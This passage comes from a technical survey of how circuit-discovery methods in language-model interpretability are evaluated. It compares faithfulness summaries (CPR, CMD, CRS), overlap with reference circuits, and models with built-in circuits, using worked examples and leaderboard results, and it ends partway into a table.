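In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG for scoring edges but changed how they chose edges from the scores. They noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. Their first technique, bootstrapping, recomputes the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts and drops edges whose sign is unstable. The second fills a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, then fills the rest by the absolute value of the scores. The third uses integer programming to choose all the edges together, instead of adding them greedily as the baseline does.

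They combined these techniques differently for the two scores. For CMD, they used integer programming with the fixed share of positive edges. For CPR, they replaced the fixed share with bootstrapping to keep consistently positive edges, because edges that work against the answer lower CPR.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025). Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores as starting values for edge pruning, which refines them by training. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores. They reported that the hybrid had the best CMD and CPR on the leaderboard at the time.

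The hybrid has results for only three task-model combinations. The table compares it with the edge-selection entry and two baselines on those three, listing CMD first and CPR second.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.04 / 1.55 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.03 / 1.41 |
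| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 1.83 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 | 0.04 / 1.55 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the score, and they single out edge selection for CMD and the hybrid for CPR. The hybrid clearly leads on CPR for IOI, but the CMD results are much closer. Edge selection beats the hybrid by only 0.01 in each of the two IOI columns, and the hybrid has a slightly better average CMD because it scores better on MCQA. EAP-IG-activations, a baseline, matches the hybrid's average CMD.

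Differences of 0.01 are too small to rank these methods. They could come from the smallest circuits alone. The baseline scores also appear to repeat values from MIB's public test set, although the table labels them all as private test set results. Arad and colleagues did not measure the methods' running time.

A method that does well on one model may not do well on another. The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its CMD on IOI is 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, much closer to the random baseline of 0.72. Edge selection, which did well elsewhere, has a CMD of 0.45 on MCQA in Llama, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

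### Results in 2026

Researchers have continued to use both scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) tested RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass through a model's nonlinear operations. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the best average CMD over three random seeds on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses a different way of tracing circuits and reports CPR and CMD scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks.

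Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution trains one ranking for all circuit sizes at once. By September 2026, it led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The full model always contributes 0.25 to this score, so the nine smaller circuits must have a weighted average faithfulness of about 7, far above the full model's value of 1.

*Slaying the Hydra* compares node-level circuits on MIB's public test set by CMD, where lower is better. An untuned run of its search method averages about 0.24 over twelve combinations of task and model. The published Matryoshka circuits average about 0.92, which is worse than the 0.75 scored by a ranking that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model. EAP-IG-inputs does much better than either method, at 0.07, but it could discard individual edges rather than only whole nodes.

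## How the choice of summary changes which method wins

*Slaying the Hydra* shows two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, each based on a different ranking of attention heads. The smallest circuits from the first ranking recover much of the behaviour. Circuits from the second recover nothing until they include about 1% of the heads, and then they overshoot.

| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | Circuit recognition score |
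|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late, overshooting | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

CPR is the area under the curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so higher is better in every column. The late curve wins on the first two summaries and clearly loses on the third.

### Giving small circuits more weight

The circuit recognition score (CRS) caps each value at 1 and averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

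CRS = Σ w_j · min(1, f(C_j)) / Σ w_j

Here f(C_j) is the faithfulness of the circuit at the j-th size. Its weight w_j is half the distance between the logarithms of the two neighbouring sizes. The smallest and largest sizes have only one neighbour, so their weight is the full distance between their logarithm and that neighbour's. The idea comes from information retrieval and drug screening, where a ranking is useful if the good candidates are near the top.

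MIB's ten sizes are spaced almost evenly on this scale, so each gets 9% or 11% of the weight. The four sizes up to 1% together get 39% of the weight, compared with 1.4% in CPR. A curve that is zero at all four therefore loses 0.39, nearly all of the late curve's shortfall.

The table adds CRS to the four invented rankings from the previous section.

| Ranking | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
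| A: good small circuits, slightly weak large ones | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| B: poor small circuits, exact match from 20% of edges | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| C: fairly good small circuits, overshoot up to 2 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D: nothing until the whole model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The three summaries give three different orders. From best to worst, the methods rank C, B, A on CPR; B, A, C on 1 − CMD; and C, A, B on CRS.

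C wins on CRS because the cap keeps its overshoot from affecting the score. If C matched the model exactly wherever it now overshoots, its CRS would still be 0.67, but its 1 − CMD would rise from 0.50 to 0.99. Wu and Barez's NDF treats overshoot as an error. Replacing the capped value with NDF and keeping the logarithmic weights would put A first with 0.61, ahead of B with 0.41 and C with 0.37.

CRS is also sensitive to rounding when the model has few components. Qwen3-1.7B has 448 attention heads, so 0.1% and 0.2% of them are both less than one head. About a fifth of the score depends on how the evaluation rounds those two sizes.

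### How overshoot raises CPR

Any area above 1 adds to CPR and makes up for shortfalls at other sizes. The same area lowers 1 − CMD by an equal amount, so a reader can recover it from the two published numbers:

area above 1 = ( CPR − (1 − CMD) ) / 2

This works only if both scores come from the same curve. For the late Qwen3 curve, the overshoot area is (1.01 − 0.95)/2 = 0.03. Without it, CPR would be 0.98, still higher than the early curve's 0.94. The logarithmic weights therefore reverse the result for these two curves, and the cap makes little difference. For some methods, though, overshoot makes up most of the score.

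### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues designed Matryoshka Attribution to learn one ranking that works at every circuit size. It gives each component a score, initially 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a budget k at random, with every whole number from 1 to one less than the number of components equally likely.
2. Add the same constant to all the scores and pass each result through the sigmoid function, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Choose the constant so that these values add up to k.
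3. Run the model on a clean prompt, mixing each component's current output with its output on the corrupted prompt. A value of 0.7 keeps 70% of the current output.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. After training, the evaluation keeps the top-scoring components in full and ablates the rest.

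Arora and colleagues chose this objective partly to avoid the penalty that other mask-learning methods place on the number of components kept. That penalty needs tuning, and each setting favours one circuit size. Training separate masks to cover all sizes took about 50 times as much computation as their method. They also wanted to train on the quantity that matters to the researcher, instead of using an attribution formula and hoping that its scores lead to good circuits.

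In practice, the average logit difference during training is very close to CPR. Budgets are spread evenly over circuit sizes, so this average approximates the area under an unnormalized faithfulness curve. The logit difference has no upper limit, and training keeps increasing it after the circuit has matched the full model.

Matryoshka averages 5.6 on the MIB leaderboard and beats the runner-up by at least 45.9% on every model-task combination. On the validation set, its edge-level CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small is 10.59, which requires a weighted average faithfulness of about 14 in the nine smaller circuits.

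Arora and colleagues themselves point out that overshoot can offset poor faithfulness elsewhere and that large circuits dominate CPR. They therefore report a second score, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the clean prompt's answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. These are the edge-level averages on MIB's validation set:

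| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Matryoshka, budgets spread evenly | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka, budgets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 6.29 | 0.92 |

The standard version of Matryoshka has four times the CPR of EAP-IG but lower compactness. Sampling small budgets more often during training closes most of the compactness gap and lowers CPR only slightly. Changing the optimizer as well raises compactness to 0.94, with a CPR of 5.89. The method can therefore find good small circuits if training emphasizes them. Compactness also has a weakness, because it counts a lead of 0.1 logits the same as a lead of 10.

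### How much of the lead is overshoot

*Slaying the Hydra* divides the area under each curve into the parts below and above 1, and finds that most of Matryoshka's CPR lead comes from the part above 1. The researchers have a stake in this result because they propose both CRS and a competing method, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner, the search method mentioned earlier, looks for sets of components that do the most damage when removed together, starting with large sets and shrinking them during training.

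On the twelve model-task pairs from MIB's public test set, Matryoshka's average CMD was worse than D's, and 1 − CMD adds up to 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka can do worse than D because a circuit with a faithfulness of 3 is twice as far from 1 as a circuit that does nothing. Matryoshka's average curve rises slightly earlier than JuntaLearner's on these pairs, and it has the higher CRS for faithfulness, so its low total doesn't mean that its circuits fail to recover the behaviour.

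The JuntaLearner results come from one untuned run with one random seed per pair, although the researchers had used some MIB validation data to choose its training objective. Both methods ranked nodes, whereas Matryoshka's leaderboard entry ranks edges. Even so, overshoot must also make up most of the leaderboard score, because the area below 1 can't exceed 1 and so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 comes from overshoot.

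Much of this overshoot comes from the training goal and could be avoided. Arora and colleagues used different goals to train node-level rankings for ten tasks. Maximizing the logit difference gave an average CPR of 1.67, while minimizing the distance from the full model, as in CMD, gave 0.96. Compactness was 0.52 both times, so the circuits with higher CPR did not choose the right answer more often, averaged over circuit sizes. Arora and colleagues did not report CMD for these rankings, but an average CPR close to 1 suggests that much of the overshoot was gone.

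### Training direction

The main experiments in *Slaying the Hydra* cover five tasks in each of three models. Circuits consist of attention heads. For each method, CRS summarizes three curves: faithfulness, kill (damage to the task when the circuit is removed) and net (kill minus damage to other tasks). The table gives the averages for the leading methods. Exact patching and EAP rank heads by signed effect.

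| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each pair and score | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The first row has an advantage because the researchers tried between 24 and 76 configurations for each pair and picked the one that scored highest on the metric they report. The second row is a fairer comparison, though they also chose its settings by results on the same five tasks. That row is almost level with exact patching, so the averages give little reason to prefer JuntaLearner's circuits. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest Llama-3.1-8B task, it took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97.

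The comparison with Matryoshka is more uneven. Matryoshka beats the one-setting version of JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen pairs, but loses on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen. Matryoshka's worst faithfulness score, 0.42, is better than any other method's worst, but its worst net score is slightly negative.

Matryoshka trains by keeping the circuit and ablating the complement, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit, as a removal test does. Chen and colleagues' AND and OR gates showed that these two tests require different heads. If two heads are redundant, Matryoshka can therefore rank one of them late, while JuntaLearner's training favors putting both near the top. The reverse is true for two heads that work only together.

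Arora and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they changed the direction within a single method. They trained a version of Matryoshka to ablate the top-ranked components and produce the corrupted prompt's answer. It did better on reversed forms of CPR and compactness, which measure the effect of ablating the circuit, and worse on the standard forms. But direction doesn't explain everything, since also rewarding sets that restored the behaviour in a corrupted run did not improve faithfulness in JuntaLearner's tuning runs.

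The choice of summary also affects how Matryoshka compares with JuntaLearner. On faithfulness over the fifteen pairs, Matryoshka has the highest CPR and the lowest 1 − CMD of the methods compared side by side, but its CRS is close to JuntaLearner's. Their total CPR over all three kinds of curve is nearly equal, at 41.2 for Matryoshka and 41.1 for the tuned JuntaLearner.

### Which summary to use

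CPR suits finding helpful components and CMD suits matching the model, as Mueller and colleagues intended, provided the size of the circuit matters little. For a circuit small enough to study by hand, CRS or compactness is more informative, but both need a separate check for overshoot. Kill and net are more useful for disabling a behaviour, because removing a faithful circuit may leave backup components that can still produce it.

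Reporting the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness is no safer than reporting an area. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The two models tie at a target of 85% faithfulness, which both reach with the same number of edges. The standard model's circuits are more faithful between about 64 and 512 edges, and it has the larger net area, 0.87 against 0.60. But its curve flattens after 85–90%, so it needs a much larger circuit to approach full faithfulness, while the adversarially trained model's curve keeps climbing steeply. This plateau is not visible in either the circuit size at 85% or the area.

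Publishing the whole curve lets readers see where a method starts to work, whether it overshoots and where it levels off. They can also calculate whichever summary they need, which they can't do from the area alone. *Slaying the Hydra* plots the individual MIB curves behind its totals, so readers can check its claim about overshoot pair by pair.

Curves averaged over many tasks can still hide failures, so *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* releases every measured value at all ten circuit sizes. In its tables for circuits with 5% of the edges, 17 of EAP's 59 scores are below 0.3, and four are zero or negative, even on the kind of data used to find the circuit. Its faithfulness curves do not show this weakness.

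## Overlap with a reference circuit and why it can disagree with faithfulness

Overlap is the number of nodes or edges in a reference circuit that also appear in the discovered circuit. The reference is usually a circuit that other researchers worked out by hand. Unlike the scores so far, overlap doesn't require running the model with parts of it ablated. Researchers judged the first automated search methods by overlap in 2023, reasoning that a method that recovers known circuits should also find unknown ones.

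### Counting the matches

If D is the discovered circuit and R the reference, the usual scores are

precision = |D ∩ R| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ R| / |R|

IoU = |D ∩ R| / |D ∪ R|

Precision is the share of the discovered circuit that belongs to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the search found. Intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across both circuits, so both missing and extra parts lower it.

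Suppose a model has 20 edges and the reference circuit contains five of them. A search method ranks all 20, and the reference edges come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th and 10th.

| Edges kept | Reference edges among them | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
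| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The false-positive rate is the share of the 15 non-reference edges that the circuit includes. Plotting recall against this rate as the cutoff moves gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-reference edge. Here, the reference edge ranks higher in 67 of the 75 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5.

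Conmy and colleagues used AUC to compare ACDC with two earlier methods. With KL divergence as the search metric and resample ablation, ACDC had the highest edge-level AUC of the three methods on all three tasks, scoring 0.87 on IOI, 0.85 on Greater-Than and 0.98 on Docstring. When ACDC optimized each task's own metric instead, its AUC fell to 0.59 on IOI and to 0.46 on Greater-Than, the latter slightly worse than a random ranking. Syed and colleagues later reported that EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the same three tasks, and concluded that EAP outperformed all earlier methods.

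A method can have a high AUC and still select many wrong edges, because most edges lie outside the reference circuit. The hand-built IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' count, which leaves about 31,450 others in GPT-2 small. A circuit with 90% recall and a 3% false-positive rate would contain about 937 correct edges and 944 wrong ones.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues asked whether circuits that match a reference are also faithful. They scored every edge of GPT-2 small with EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks, then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of the smaller ones was faithful. They started each circuit from the logits and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit. They then pruned any node left without an input or an output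 and measured normalized faithfulness with resample ablation.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the EAP circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Levels off at about 0.6, while activation patching quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Below activation patching up to 500 edges, but eventually above 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 to 99 | About 0.1 below EAP-IG in small circuits |
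| Capital-Country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | At least 0.2 below EAP-IG at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | None until the circuit has 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | About halfway at 2,000 edges, where EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

EAP had done well on overlap, but the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%. The 90% is recall over nodes, so these circuits could still lack important connections between those nodes. The hand-built IOI circuit also excludes MLP blocks, so overlap with it can't show whether a discovered circuit connects them properly.

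Subject-verb agreement had no hand-built reference circuit, so Hanna and colleagues compared the EAP and EAP-IG circuits with those from activation patching. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, in both nodes and edges. But EAP's circuit was unfaithful at that size, while the EAP-IG and activation-patching circuits had good faithfulness.

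They attribute this mainly to one edge, from the input embedding to the first MLP block, which EAP ranked too low and every other method ranked highly. Without that edge, the MLP block receives the embedding of "key" from the corrupted prompt instead of "keys", and passes the wrong information to every later node that depends on it. EAP also selected many heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit. Such a head receives only corrupted inputs, so it contributes nothing and the pruning step removes it. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning removed the entire circuit.

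The failure may be specific to small models or small circuits. Hanna and colleagues found no complete failure of this kind in GPT-2 XL or Pythia-2.8B, but they did not test very small circuits in those models and used only 100 examples per task.

### Ninety percent overlap and zero faithfulness

A small model shows how one edge can have this effect. The input E is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. E feeds an MLP block B, which feeds four heads. Every node passes on the value it receives, and the output is the sum of the four heads and B. The reference circuit has ten edges: one from E to B, four from B to the heads, four from the heads to the output, and one from B to the output. No other edge in the model matters.

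| Circuit | Reference edges included | IoU | Output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Without the edge from one head to the output | 9 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Without the edge from E to B | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Only E to B, B to one head, that head to the output, and B to the output | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The second and third circuits have the same precision, recall and IoU, but the second does most of the task and the third does none of it. The four-edge circuit is also more faithful than the third, despite having less than half its overlap. These scores weight every edge equally, but everything in this model depends on the edge from E to B.

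Hanna and colleagues' rankings in GPT-2 small show the same problem. Over all edges, EAP's ranking agreed with exact activation patching better than EAP-IG's did. EAP-IG generally agreed better only among the top 50 or so edges, but its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Most of the 32,491 edges hardly affect the task, so agreement on their order has little value.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

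Researchers also use overlap to ask whether a model solves two tasks the same way. Hanna and colleagues tested this by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. To include pairs likely to share a mechanism, they added two variants of Greater-Than (one about prices, one about number sequences) and Country-Capital, the reverse of Capital-Country. For each of the nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness. They then divided that circuit's faithfulness on another task by the faithfulness of the other task's own circuit.

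Across pairs of tasks, cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node IoU and 0.83 with edge IoU. Node overlap explained 74% of the variance, and adding edge overlap did not improve the fit. However, much of the correlation comes from pairs at the extremes. Circuits for variants of the same task shared many parts and were usually faithful on each other's tasks, while most unrelated pairs had little overlap and almost no cross-task faithfulness. A different choice of tasks could have given a different correlation.

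Overlap was less informative between those extremes. The Hypernymy and Capital-Country circuits had a node IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The circuits for the price and sequence variants of Greater-Than had a similar node IoU of 0.64, but each worked well on the other variant.

IoU doesn't depend on the order of the two circuits, so a prediction based on it alone must be the same in both directions. The best single prediction for 0.61 and 0.2 is about 0.4, which is off by about 0.2 each time.

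Circuit size is one reason the two directions differ. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, so it is more likely to include what another task needs. Suppose a 1,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 250-edge circuit. Their IoU is 0.25, the same as for two 625-edge circuits that share 250 edges. In the first case, the large circuit can probably perform the small one's task, but the small circuit lacks three quarters of the large one's edges. In the second case, each circuit lacks 60% of the other's edges.

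Unlike IoU, recall depends on which circuit is treated as the reference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a similar directed measure because IoU misses cases where one circuit contains another. It found that circuits from low-frequency inputs contained a larger share of the edges in high-frequency circuits than the reverse. The low-frequency circuits also transferred better, by 4.7 to 20.4 percentage points in five models.

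When Hanna and colleagues tried recall on their nine tasks, it reflected the Hypernymy circuit's broad coverage but overestimated how well some circuits would transfer, including between Hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks. Recall can overestimate transfer because a circuit can contain most of another circuit's edges and still lack the ones that matter most.

### How much overlap counts as high

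The same pair of circuits can look similar or unrelated depending on whether overlap is measured in nodes or edges. In Hanna and colleagues' experiment, the circuits for every pair of tasks had a node IoU of at least about 25%, while edge IoU was often between 5% and 15%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two IOI circuits with a node IoU of 64.2% and an edge IoU of 4.1%. These circuits contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the model's nodes. Random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 54%, so most of the node overlap comes from the circuits' size. The low edge overlap suggests that the circuits connect their shared nodes differently.

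An overlap can also be well above chance and still small. Two random circuits in GPT-2 small, one with 300 edges and one with 1,000, would share about nine edges. Circuits of these sizes with an IoU of 0.05 share about 62, which is nearly seven times as many but only about a fifth of the smaller circuit.

Ties can also inflate the overlap score. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared a dense model with one with 75% sparse weights, and found that many attention heads had identical scores. Overlap between the two models' top heads was high when a fixed rule broke the ties, but fell sharply with random tie-breaking. The fixed rule had probably picked the same heads in both models for reasons unrelated to the task.

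Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can support different conclusions about a whole model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks that test formal language skills, such as grammar, and five that test functional skills, such as reasoning and factual recall. If models use separate mechanisms for the two groups of tasks, circuits should resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group.

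| Pair of tasks | Median edge IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

IoU barely separates the two groups. Cross-task faithfulness separates them more clearly, although all the values are low. Circuit size also limits IoU, which can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger one's. The circuits for subject-verb agreement averaged 0.71% of a model's edges, and those for answering questions about coloured objects averaged 3.00%. Two circuits of these average sizes would have an IoU of only about 0.24 even if the larger contained the smaller.

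### What a reference can reveal

Overlap can still detect omissions that faithfulness misses. For example, if a circuit lacks a name mover head and a negative head whose effects cancel out, comparing it with a reference that lists both heads reveals that they are missing.

In Conmy and colleagues' experiments on IOI, ACDC failed to recover the negative heads, which work against the answer, when it optimized logit difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which keep many more edges. On the Hypernymy task in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, but neither circuit found by activation patching was fully faithful. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may also have left out important heads of this kind.

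They therefore suggest that overlap could measure completeness, provided the reference is itself complete. They would still prefer a measure that needs no reference, since hand-built circuits may be unreliable. The list of missing parts is more useful than the score, because a circuit with 24 of the 26 IOI heads has a recall of 92% whether it lacks two minor backup heads or both negative heads.

### Weighting edges by importance

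Hanna and colleagues propose that overlap measures account for each edge's importance, to bring them closer to faithfulness. One example is a weighted graph edit distance, which sums the differences between each edge's scores in the two circuits, so a disagreement about an important edge adds more to the distance. This requires researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits, which Hanna and colleagues encourage.

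The ten-edge model shows how much weighting might help. Each edge's weight is the drop in output when that edge alone is ablated. The edge from E to B gets 5 and the other nine get 1 each, for a total of 14. Weighted overlap is the total weight of the shared edges divided by 14.

| Circuit | Plain IoU | Weighted overlap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edge from one head to the output | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
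| Without the edge from E to B | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.0 |
| The four-edge circuit | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

Weighting the edges gives different scores to the two nine-edge circuits, but the one that does nothing still scores higher than the four-edge circuit. This is because the score adds up the weights of its nine edges, even though they carry no useful signal without the first edge.

Weights also have to be accurate. If they came from EAP on subject-verb agreement, the crucial edge to the first MLP block would get a low weight, and the score would repeat the error made in the search. Hanna and colleagues had a related problem in pilot experiments for their 2025 study, where weighted edit distance and cosine similarity gave nearly the same score for all circuits. They attribute this to the EAP and EAP-IG estimates, which rank edges better than they measure effect sizes, and they went back to IoU,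 recall and cross-task faithfulness.

Some later studies do use weights, but for other purposes. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for different patterns of logical reasoning in Qwen-2.5-3B, using a weighted edit distance and two other distances. When they fine-tuned the model on one pattern, its accuracy on another changed more the closer the two circuits were. This trend held for all three distances, so it is not clear that weighted edit distance has an advantage. *MINAR* (2026), which studies networks trained to carry out classical algorithms, uses a weighted IoU based on the size of the model's own weights, though a large weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the task.

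Neither study scores a discovered circuit against a reference. Unweighted scores are still in use. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC with lower-precision arithmetic, still presents AUC against hand-built circuits as an evaluation of faithfulness, although it cites Hanna and colleagues' 0% result and reports faithfulness separately. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses unweighted edge IoU but also measures cross-task faithfulness.

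## Flawed references and multiple valid circuits

Every overlap score assumes that the reference circuit is correct and that no other circuit would do as well. The first assumption is rarely justified for hand-built references. The IOI circuit, for example, fails the greedy completeness test, so a search that finds a different circuit may be right. The second assumption can fail even when the reference is correct, because a model may contain several circuits that perform the same task.

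### Models with a built-in circuit

One way to get a trustworthy reference is to build the circuit into the model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this from a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on single positions into MLP blocks, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. It arranges these parts in layers so that each one runs after the parts it depends on, and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream.

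The compiled model that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x" uses one MLP block to mark each "x" with a 1 and one attention head to average the marks. Its other layers do nothing.

Compiled models are much simpler than ordinary trained transformers. Most of their weights and activations are zero, their variables never share dimensions, and they have no layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers use. A search method could therefore do well on a compiled model and fail on an ordinary one.

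Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic models with known circuits. They based 85 on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Before training, they assigned each step of the program to a component of a new transformer. Training then penalizes three kinds of error:

- The model gives the wrong output on an ordinary run.
- Replacing an assigned component's output with its value on another prompt has a different effect from making the same replacement in the program.
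- Replacing the output of an unassigned component changes the model's answer.

The third penalty prevents hidden computation outside the circuit. Without it, two unassigned heads could output x and −x. They would cancel in every training run, but replacing one of them would change the answer.

The weights of the resulting models are distributed much like those of ordinary models, and ACDC behaves more similarly on the two kinds of model. But the models are tiny, and each runs only one algorithm. Unassigned components can add a constant to the output, and some affect the answer under zero ablation. So even a built-in circuit is a reference only for some kinds of ablation.

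On 16 of these models, ACDC recovered the true edges better than EAP, although Syed and colleagues had found EAP better on two of three tasks with hand-built references. The artificial training may explain this difference. Gupta and colleagues noticed very small gradients in their models, which would disadvantage EAP because it relies on gradients.

### Edge recovery in MIB

MIB includes one model of this kind, trained on IOI. Mueller and colleagues know which edges belong to its circuit, so they can score edge recovery by AUC (which they call AUROC). The table compares these scores with CMD on IOI in two ordinary models. Higher AUC and lower CMD are better.

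| Method | AUC, built-in circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, corrupted-prompt values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching recovers edges worse than a random ranking, but it has the best CMD in GPT-2 small. EAP with mean ablation has the second-best AUC, but its CMD in GPT-2 small is about ten times that of EAP with corrupted-prompt values. Random rankings should have an average AUC of about 0.5, so their score of 0.44 suggests that small differences in AUC mean little here.

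Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored poorly because they ran it on fewer prompts and because it tests each edge separately. Fewer prompts would add noise, but noise pulls the score towards 0.5, so it wouldn't explain a score far below that. Signed scores are another possible cause, since a true edge with a large negative effect would be ranked at the bottom.

The reference may also include idle edges. In Gupta and colleagues' IOI model, each step of the circuit occupies a whole layer, and training does not force every head in that layer to take part. If MIB's model has the same layout, a good search could lose points for ranking idle heads low.

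The AUC and CMD scores in the table come from different models, so the table doesn't show whether edge recovery predicts faithfulness. CMD can vary widely between models, and exact patching's is 0.02 on one model and 0.49 on another. To test the relationship, researchers need both scores for the same circuits.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits with different edges work differently. In its main task, the prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. The same rule applies whichever words appear, so the words can vary without changing the task.

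They drew words from four frequency bands in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of the five conditions, they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on each dataset with five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a great deal, mostly for reasons other than word frequency. In the table, the first two columns of numbers give the average edge IoU between circuits from the same band and between circuits from different bands. The other columns show how much accuracy rises when the researchers start with the core, the edges that appear in all five conditions, and add either a band's remaining edges or the same number of random edges.

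| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Gain from random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
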